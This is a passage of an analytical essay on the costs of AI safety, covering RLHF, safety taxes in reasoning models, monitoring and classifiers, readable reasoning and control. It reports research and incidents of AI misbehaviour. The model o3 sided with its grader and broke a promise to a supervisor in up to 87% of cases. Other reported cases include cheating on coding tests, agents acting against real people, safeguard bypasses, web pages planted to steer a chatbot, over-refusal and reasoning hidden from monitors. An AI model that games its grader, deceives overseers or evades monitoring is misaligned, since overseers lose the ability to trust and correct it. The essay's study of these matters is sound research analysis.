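These studies mostly compare a model after RLHF with the raw pretrained model, not with the stricter baseline of a model trained only to be helpful. Write U for usefulness. Then the cost of RLHF as a whole has two parts:

U(raw) − U(both) = [U(raw) − U(helpful)] + [U(helpful) − U(both)],

where "helpful" is a model that raters rewarded only for helpfulness and "both" is one they rewarded for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first bracket is the cost of making the model helpful, which is normally negative. The second is the cost of the safety part.

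Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50 before RLHF, 80 after RLHF for helpfulness alone, and 74 after RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness. RLHF as a whole raises the score by 24 points, so the developer can truthfully say that alignment training made the model much more useful. But the harmlessness training lowers the score by 6 points, so a rival who leaves it out has the better product.

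InstructGPT provides no evidence about the second bracket because, as Bai and colleagues point out, OpenAI did not train it to be harmless. The training made the model better at doing what people asked, including when they asked for toxic text. When a prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no better, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

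Bai and colleagues trained some models only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless, collecting feedback on the two qualities separately. For helpfulness, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful answer. Models trained on both kinds of feedback were far harder to provoke into harmful answers than models trained only on helpfulness feedback, and workers still rated them very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, again trained both kinds of model and used the helpful-only one as the starting point for a new way of teaching harmlessness.

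These two studies therefore include the models needed to measure how much the safety part alone reduces capabilities. But the "almost-categorical no" is based on a comparison with the raw model, so it applies to RLHF as a whole.

There are signs that the safety training did make models less helpful. Reward models trained only on helpfulness feedback did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and those trained only on harmlessness feedback did worse than chance at judging helpfulness. Someone judging only helpfulness would, for example, prefer the answer with the better plan for robbing a bank. Some early versions of Anthropic's assistant responded to any hint of displeasure by recommending therapy, which made them much less useful. A multiple-choice benchmark would probably not have detected this.

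Bai and colleagues trace the problem to their data. A model can score well on harmlessness by refusing to answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Because workers had marked the more harmful answer, the feedback taught the model what to avoid but gave no examples of a thoughtful response to a bad request. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved this, and larger models were better at learning to be helpful and harmless at once. Training for harmlessness therefore did make models less helpful, but better data and larger models could reduce that loss.

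### Losses in reasoning models

Studies of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, come closer to the stricter comparison because they start from a model that is already useful. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), for example, defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the same model just before safety training, or zero if performance does not drop. This isolates the effect of the safety step, but it assigns the same tax to a method that improves reasoning as to one that leaves it unchanged.

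Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found large losses. They trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version, each response was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, the responses came from an existing dataset called SafeChain and contained long chains of reasoning. They tested the models on mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions received a harmful answer.

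| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. Its score on a mathematics competition fell from 40% to 13%. Training on a thousand examples of barely thinking may have taught it to think less about everything. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was enormous, but there was almost no development tax because the training took only ten minutes on eight chips.

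The result again depends on the baseline. The SafeChain version was 7 points less accurate than the reasoning model. It was nearly 16 points more accurate than the model before any reasoning training, but it also gave almost twice as many harmful answers. Reasoning training had removed much of the original model's safety, and SafeChain training restored only part of it.

SafeChain had mixed results on two other reasoning models. One lost only 1 point on the science questions, perhaps because the SafeChain examples came from a closely related model, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. The other lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

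Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training. Their conclusion is narrow because they trained the model to imitate a small set of examples and did not use RLHF. Leading laboratories have far more data and can train for safety and reasoning together. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, described a final round of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning.

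Other researchers have treated the loss as an engineering problem, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce it. One team found a better trade-off between safety and performance when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning. Another team froze the parts of the model most important for reasoning while training it for safety. *SAVeR$^2$* proposes reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that a computer can check. OpenAI's partial repair of InstructGPT suggests such work can recover a good deal of the lost performance.

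These measurements fit a pattern in which RLHF makes language models more useful overall, but adding more safety training makes them less useful. The first round of RLHF made models much more useful because it taught them to respond to requests. Once a model can do that, further training to refuse harmful requests can add less usefulness and remove more.

### What cheaper RLHF does to the gap

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that OpenAI also cut the time RLHF took from about nine months to three. But a careless developer needs nearly all of that work as much as a careful one does, because a product that doesn't do what users ask won't sell. Suppose that a safe transformative system needs RLHF and then five years of work on how to judge tasks that people can't judge on their own, while a dangerous one needs only RLHF. If RLHF takes three months instead of nine, both systems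 arrive six months sooner and the gap is still five years. Leike's warning that existing techniques will stop working on more capable models is about the need for that extra work.

RLHF also lacks the property AE Studio most wants in a technique, which is that nobody can get the benefit without the safety. Anthropic trained a helpful-only assistant by leaving out the harmlessness feedback, and the result was useful but easy to provoke into harmful responses. Competition can therefore make every company adopt RLHF without making any of them include harmlessness feedback.

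Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, writes in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that researchers should have to argue that a project addresses an important failure, rather than assume that any progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. He is most interested in failures too rare or too serious to train on directly, questions whose answers people can't easily check, and cases where a model appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers. Solving these problems would do more for a safe system than for a dangerous one. RLHF may still be a step towards solving them, because proposals such as debate between AIs also need a way to learn from judgements that are expensive to collect.

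### Models that learn to please the grader

A more serious doubt about RLHF is whether a model that earns high scores has learned what its developers wanted. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their feedback data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well on one reward model and used the other as an independent check. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model scored the language model higher than the second did, so some of the apparent improvement was not real.

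That experiment shows a model exploiting the quirks of a particular grader, which it can do without believing that a grader exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for a more general tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like an aligned one as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

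The researchers tested whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believed each one wanted. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and the leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the copies behave differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows. The documents described what each side wanted but not how any AI behaved, so the model could not copy an example.

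They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a single training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. They began with trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Training made comparatively little difference when the conflict was between two of those three.

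A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
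| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was already breaking its promise at a rate close to the 87% before it had read any documents. A test of whether the model would falsify records showed a similar pattern, with a small difference early in training and a large one late.

The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, as the 9% shows, but its honesty depended on that belief. A developer who tested such a model in a setting where it expected a reward for honesty would get excellent results, but would learn little from them about what it would do when it expected no reward or no grader. More training against bad behaviour might teach the model only what graders look for.

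Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. It also gave higher readings for two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. But the o3 results come from one training run, most of the tasks were short, and the extra training on documents may have had unintended effects on the models.

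In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the test may have missed it. Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable results and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

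### Why such traits might spread

Researchers have begun to work out mathematically when training should favour a trait like this. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduce a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

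change in the average trait = covariance of trait and success ÷ average success.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the average success rate is 44%. If training makes each way of working more common in proportion to its success, the formula gives a change of 0.032 ÷ 0.44, or about 7 percentage points, so the share of attempts in which the model thinks about its grader rises from 20% to 27%. If the success rates stay the same, the share passes 50% after four rounds and 90% after nine. Thinking about the grader becomes more common because it is correlated with success, even though nobody rewards it directly.

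*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows the same effect in a very simple simulated model, where traits correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with another simple mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied, because working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind does not. If this is right, the broad training that makes a model useful for many jobs may also favour reward-seeking.

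The o3 run trained for capabilities, so its results don't measure what RLHF does. The basic mechanism should still apply, because RLHF also strengthens whatever a grader scores highly. A model trained on coding tests might learn to cheat on them, while a model trained with RLHF might learn to flatter people or sound convincing, because its grader predicts people's opinions.

The effect may have been weaker in early RLHF, which seems to have changed models only a little. Bai and colleagues found that for much of the training, a model's reward rose in proportion to the square root of a measure of how far it had moved from its starting point. They suggest this could mean the model was choosing among things it could already do, much as if someone had picked the best of several answers from the original model. Companies now use far more reinforcement learning than they did then, and most of it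 isn't RLHF. The honesty of an assistant trained with RLHF in 2022 is therefore limited evidence that an assistant would be honest after a long run of capabilities training today.

The worrying case is a reward-seeking model that is as useful as an aligned one. Measurements would show little or no loss of usefulness, but developers would still have to make the model safe. The Olmo result gives some hope that they can avoid this outcome, but nobody has yet shown which features of training prevent it.

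### Whether RLHF sped up AI

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it hastened dangerous AI. He guessed that his involvement in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He thought this put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

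He mainly argued that RLHF mattered little commercially at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became important to them.

A commenter on LessWrong found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The commenter thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

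Part of the disagreement was about definitions. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 to 500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept an effect of that size. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that much of the new money would go directly towards building artificial general intelligence. If RLHF was responsible for at least half of this, its share was at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's "few days" isn't directly comparable with these figures because it measures one person's contribution, not a product's effect.

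Christiano and the commenter still disagreed about whether simpler training would have done as well. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. He believed it succeeded because anyone could easily talk to it, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. The commenter replied that good examples are hard to write, and that RLHF gives a developer much finer control, including over the kind of controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail.

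The evidence is mixed. Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained by imitation and the other with RLHF, and thought the difference was modest. But the first model had learned to imitate its own answers that people rated highest, which some researchers count as a form of RLHF. The comparison therefore suggests that one particular algorithm added little, but it is weaker evidence about the value of human feedback. In an earlier and cleaner comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a baseline that had only imitated written examples. This is a clear advantage, but the study didn't measure how many customers or investors it attracted.

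The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a natural experiment. It became notorious in early 2023 for hostile conversations, and outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The commenter thought RLHF made the difference between a product that could be sold and one that couldn't. One participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Some users also planted web pages for the chatbot to find in its searches, in order to steer it.

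Another participant suggested that RLHF might add little to a model's good answers but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that bad answers are what companies care about when they decide whether to release a product. If so, harmlessness training helped make chatbots commercially possible. It could then have made models more useful to the company, even if a helpful-only model would score higher on every benchmark. The safety part of RLHF, and not only the helpful part, would also have contributed to the acceleration.

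Christiano and the commenter also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. The commenter noted that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI. DeepMind had trained an assistant called Sparrow with human feedback, but Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, had moved to DeepMind by then. These ties to OpenAI make it hard to find a case independent enough to settle the disagreement.

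Christiano thinks a few weeks' acceleration was worth it, because researchers need to solve basic alignment problems before they can study harder ones, and because most useful safety work will happen when AI is close to being dangerous. He also argues that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up suddenly. But he concedes that he had expected the methods that build on RLHF, such as debate, to start working on fairly small models, and that the models had to be about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, which he calls the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

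The commenter worried less about the lost weeks than about how many companies ChatGPT drew into the race. To the commenter, Google and Microsoft seemed less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and harder to regulate. Another participant replied that large companies often support regulation that burdens their smaller competitors. If the commenter is right, RLHF may have made it less likely that whoever builds transformative AI will choose the safe design, which would increase the expected gap even if the gap itself did not change.

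## What the costs of monitoring and control show

A developer needs something like RLHF to sell a chatbot but can sell one without monitoring and control, so the cost of these measures is easier to attribute to safety. That cost includes computing power for the models that do the checking, delays, harmless work that the checks block, people's time, and any capability a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable.

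### Computing power, false alarms and delay

The best-documented example is Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests or answers and can stop the main model from responding. In Anthropic's tests of the first version, the classifiers cut the success rate of advanced attempts to trick Claude past its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But they also increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. These drawbacks made the first version less practical to deploy, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes its successor.

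Anthropic puts the extra computing cost of the new version at about 1%, and it refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The main change was to check in two stages. A cheap probe, which looks at patterns of activity inside the model, screens everything, and a more powerful classifier examines only what the probe finds suspicious. If the probe costs e and passes a share f of the traffic to a classifier that costs c, then

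overhead = e + f × c.

To use invented figures, if a probe adds 0.5% overhead and passes 2% of traffic to a classifier that adds 25% to the traffic it checks, the total overhead is 1%. The overhead is low because the heavier computation is concentrated on a small share of traffic, much as Gooen proposes for dangerous tasks.

Monitoring AI agents seems to cost more. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's safety monitoring at about 20%. The two companies' figures are for different tasks, since Anthropic's classifiers screen for a limited set of dangerous subjects, while OpenAI monitors for anything an agent does without authorisation.

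The overhead of monitoring also depends on how much of a company's work the monitors cover. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). If monitors add 20% to the cost of the work they cover, covering half of a company's work raises its total bill by 10%, and covering all of it raises the bill by 20%.

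People have to review some alarms, and companies publish much less about the cost of this work. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of them. At five minutes each, the 500 false alarms take nearly 42 hours to review, a full day's work for more than five people. If the agents take a hundred million actions a day, the company needs over 500 reviewers unless the monitor becomes more accurate, even if the computing overhead stays at 1%.

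Delay is hard to see from outside, and percentage overheads don't include it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. Before resuming, it had to tighten controls on internet access, add live monitoring and reconsider how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). UK AISI reported the incident in August and resumed most testing around the start of October.

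OpenAI also accepted a delay when it withdrew a popular internal system for more testing. One of its employees wrote that this "bodes quite well for safety", because the company had slowed its own work to do it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed, but thought it was bad that such a step counted as good news.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic incurred most of these costs in a single case in 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, the company gave it only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

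On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, and Anthropic tells the user. Project Glasswing's members got the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

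The first drawback was a delay of about two months, during which most customers could not buy a model of this class. Safety may not explain the whole delay. Fable 5 costs less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview did, and Anthropic may have needed some of the time to make the model cheaper.

Second, the safeguards weakened some answers. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. When they triggered, users got an answer from Opus 4.8, which is much better for them than a refusal. But the effect varied widely between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist lost much of the benefit of the new model, while a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

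One of the safeguards was hidden from the people it affected. Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the model's 319-page system card saying that Anthropic had made Claude less effective at helping to develop leading language models, because recent models can speed up their own development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026) and announced on 11 June that these requests would also fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. A hidden safeguard can do harm beyond the answers it weakens, because a researcher who gets a poor result can't tell whether the idea was bad or the safeguard had weakened the answer.

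The next day the US government applied export controls to both models because, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. The order restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

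Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The safeguards also required more staff. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams, and after the suspension it began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses.

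Nearly all of these costs came from preventing misuse of a model rather than from aligning the model itself, so they do not measure the gap. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, and Anthropic expects them to be equally well aligned, so comparing them can't show what alignment costs.

The costs were also low because most customers do not need the abilities that Anthropic withheld. Sending a request to a weaker model makes the answer safer by making it less capable, which is reasonable for 5% of sessions but much less useful for a transformative system. If such a system hands its most powerful work to a weaker model, the result won't be transformative unless the weaker model can do that work, in which case it may be dangerous too.

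The limit on helping to build language models is the safeguard most clearly connected to the gap, because it keeps careless developers from using a tool that would make a dangerous system cheaper to build. But it also keeps the tool from careful outsiders, and it doesn't stop a company from using its own unrestricted models. Its effect on the gap therefore depends on which developers are closest to transformative AI and how careful they are.

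### What a low price proves

A low cost is evidence that developers can afford a safety measure. The fall in cost from 23.7% to about 1% is good evidence that engineers can make a safeguard much cheaper once they try, so a high cost today is a poor reason to give up on a safeguard.

A monitor that never raised an alarm would be very cheap, so any figure for a monitor's cost needs to come with evidence that the monitor works. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. The tests of Anthropic's classifiers are encouraging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the newer system, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

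The cost of monitoring also depends on how strong the model is, and it can change within months. Each of Anthropic's checks became cheaper, but a stronger model needed more of them. In January 2026 its new classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In June the safeguards on Fable 5 triggered in up to 5% of sessions. The figures are not directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests and some of those blocked in June were dangerous. But Anthropic said it had deliberately blocked a broader range of requests. It had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer certain this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific work.

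Two figures from one company aren't enough to predict what monitoring and control would cost for a system far more capable than Fable 5. Even an accurate prediction would leave out the cost of building a system that monitors can understand. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for UK AISI, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

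### What readable reasoning costs

One of those properties is that reasoning models write down their intermediate steps in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking this text for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only what a model does. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn that this way of monitoring models may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

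Keeping a model's reasoning readable may require extra computation, a "monitorability tax". Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is just as capable and easier to monitor, but it uses more computation in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens at 10 units of computation each, and the small one needs 8,000 tokens at 2 units each. The total rises by 60%, from 10,000 units to 16,000, and the user may also wait longer.

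Developers may also have to give up some performance gains during training to keep a model's written reasoning reliable. Rewarding a model for what it writes in its reasoning can improve its performance at first, but too much of this makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

Designing a model so that its reasoning stays visible could cost more. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved the performance of its forthcoming model Astra with a technique that leaves less of the reasoning visible. The technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs a model's layers more than once before the model writes the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who thought much of the reaction was hype, gives the example of an earlier model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice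 to get the depth of a 44-layer model without storing more parameters.

A looped model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything, so it needs to write out fewer intermediate steps. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this lets a company get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Looping may also reduce training costs. Comments on the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* point out that a developer can train a looped model with few repetitions and then increase the number when the model is in use. An ordinary model's depth is fixed after training, and a deeper one is slower and more expensive to train.

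OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. According to the forum post, OpenAI probably used fewer repetitions than would have been practical. That restraint is a monitorability tax, but we can't tell from the depth alone how much performance the company gave up.

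Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Redwood Research wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much hidden reasoning their designs allow, so that scientists can debate how much performance is worth giving up. Such reports would be better evidence about the gap than another estimate of what a classifier costs, because they concern what developers would have to give up in the design itself.

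### Readable reasoning as part of the gap

Suppose that the nearest transformative design costs u to build and reasons in a form that people can't read, and that the nearest readable one costs r. If a safe system has to be readable, and also needs a monitor that costs m and other safety work that costs s, the gap is

G = (r + m + s) − u = (r − u) + m + s.

The term r − u is the extra cost of a readable design. A cheaper monitor reduces only m. If u is 70, r is 90, m is 1 and s is 9, the gap is 30, and a free monitor would reduce it to 29.

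Developers might instead find a way to check a system whose reasoning they can't read. If this check costs i, they can build the safe system with whichever approach is cheaper. The table compares three cases, again with invented numbers. In all three, the nearest dangerous system costs 70 and the other safety work costs 9.

| Case | Cheapest safe system | Gap | Gap if the monitor were free |
|---|---|---|---|
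| The nearest design is readable anyway | 70 + 1 + 9 = 80 | 10 | 9 |
| A readable design costs 20 more | 90 + 1 + 9 = 100 | 30 | 29 |
| A readable design costs 20 more, but checking an unreadable one costs 12 | 70 + 12 + 9 = 91 | 21 | 21 |

The monitor costs 1 unit in both of the first two cases, but one gap is three times the other. In the last case, the price of a text-reading monitor doesn't affect the gap, because the cheapest safe system doesn't use one.

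Current reasoning models still write much of their reasoning in words, so companies may give up little today by keeping it readable. But writing everything out is not very efficient, and Hashim reports that some researchers expect competition to push companies towards designs that do less of it. Companies might still be able to check a system whose reasoning they can't read, because the probes in Anthropic's classifiers, and similar ones that OpenAI uses on its own agents, use activity inside a model instead of its text. However, developers usually have to train a probe on examples of what it should detect, whereas someone reading plain text may notice a problem that nobody expected.

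A readable design might also not be enough. Pachocki thinks monitoring models' reasoning could become harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture, though he believes OpenAI can do things to strengthen it. If a model's text stays in English but becomes a worse guide to its behaviour, a developer could pay the full cost of keeping the text readable and still have to spend more on checking.

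### Monitoring for a limited period

Supporters of control can object that this sets too high a standard for a safe system. On their view, even a system that can't be trusted without supervision is safe enough if it does useful work, such as alignment research, without causing serious harm for as long as people need it. If monitoring and restrictions can ensure this, the system and its safeguards together may be the nearest safe system.

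Monitoring and control could greatly narrow the cost gap between the nearest dangerous system and the nearest safe one. Suppose the nearest dangerous system costs 70 and a fully aligned one costs 100. If safeguards costing 5 make the dangerous system safe enough for the relevant period, the nearest safe system costs 75 and the gap falls from 30 to 5. The gap is then just the cost of the safeguards, so cheap safeguards mean a small gap. Monitoring also has an advantage over RLHF, because a careless developer can already build the dangerous system without monitoring. The exception is a monitor that catches ordinary mistakes, which makes agents more useful to everyone, including careless developers.

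The argument works only if the system remains transformative under the restrictions. It also depends on how long the system must be used. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that the safeguards fail and the system causes a catastrophe. Someone willing to accept a total risk of 10% could use it for ten months. Eight months of alignment research would fit within that limit, but three years would raise the total risk to about 30%.

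This argument also depends on whether the models' reasoning is readable. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the think tank AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. If safeguards that cost 5 work only on a readable design, and that design costs 90 instead of 70, the temporary safe system costs 95 and the gap is 25.

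## How the safety a system needs changes as it grows more capable

Anthropic made each of its safety checks cheaper, but Fable 5 needed more of them than earlier models did. Whether a technique that is cheap now will be enough for transformative AI depends on how fast the need for safety grows, which is largely what the disagreement over profitable safety work is about. Today's techniques might still be enough if the need levels off, but if it grows faster than capability, they will meet a shrinking share of it, however little they cost.

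### Safety tax functions

A safety tax function describes how much safety a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that two ideas people sometimes use are special cases of this function. One is that the alignment problem can be solved, after which spending on it could stop. The other is that developers must pay a safety tax, a fixed share of spending that always goes to safety.

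Engineers have to solve some safety problems only once. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also protect buildings much larger than their inventors had in mind. Other problems need work indefinitely, as in computer security, where each advance in computing gives attackers new ways to break in. Many problems are a mixture, requiring a large effort at first and a smaller one afterwards.

Let C be the total spent so far on making the technology capable, and S(C) the total developers must have spent on safety by then to keep it safe. The tax is the ratio S(C)/C. If a single solution costs 50 and works forever, the tax is 50% when C is 100 and 5% when C is 1,000.

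This makes the tax similar to the gap. Suppose that transformative AI becomes possible when C is 100, and that keeping it safe costs another 30. If both designs share the same capability research, the dangerous system costs 100 and the safe one 130, so the gap is 30 and the tax is 30%. A developer whose products are at C = 10 can measure the tax at that level, but needs to know what it will be at C = 100.

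Cotton-Barratt expects the tax typically to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower long-run level, though there could be several peaks or none. How hard it is to stay safe depends on the height of the peak, how suddenly it comes, how long it lasts and the long-run level. A sudden peak is harder to manage than its height alone would imply. If the tax rises from 5% at C = 100 to 50% at C = 200, the required safety spending rises from 5 to 100. Developers then have to spend another 95 on safety while they spend another 100 on capability, and a safety team built for a 5% tax may not be able to grow that fast. Duration matters because rival companies might keep an agreement to spend heavily on safety for one year but not for ten.

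No amount of spending removes all risk, so each level of accepted risk has its own curve, which Cotton-Barratt calls a contour. When engineers understand a problem well, extra safety is mostly protection against accidents, and the contours lie close together. To use invented figures, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% might then raise the tax only from 10% to 12%, while for a problem as poorly understood as alignment, the same cut might raise it from 10% to 200%. A company paying 15% would face less than a 1% risk in the first case but not much less than 10% in the second, and it might not know which case it was in.

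The ratio is also hard to measure, because much work serves both safety and capability. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that a law could use to limit capability research. They consider the boundary too fuzzy to classify all work correctly, and would rather count too much work as capability research than too little. The definition used changes the measured tax. A company that spends 100 on capability and 10 on safety appears to have a tax of 10%, but if half of the safety work is really product improvement, the tax is 5 on 105, or less than 5%.

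### An example with three growth rates

As an illustration, suppose that the required safety spending is

S(C) = 0.1 × C^k,

so that the tax is 0.1 × C^(k − 1). The exponent k sets how fast the need for safety grows. The last column shows the tax for k = 1.5 after someone invents a technique that halves the price of safety.

| Capability spending C | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 1.5 at half price |
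|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 25 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.5% | 10% | 200% | 100% |

When C is 1, all three taxes are 10%, so a developer can't tell from the size of its tax which one it faces. When C is 100, the tax is 1%, 10% or 100%.

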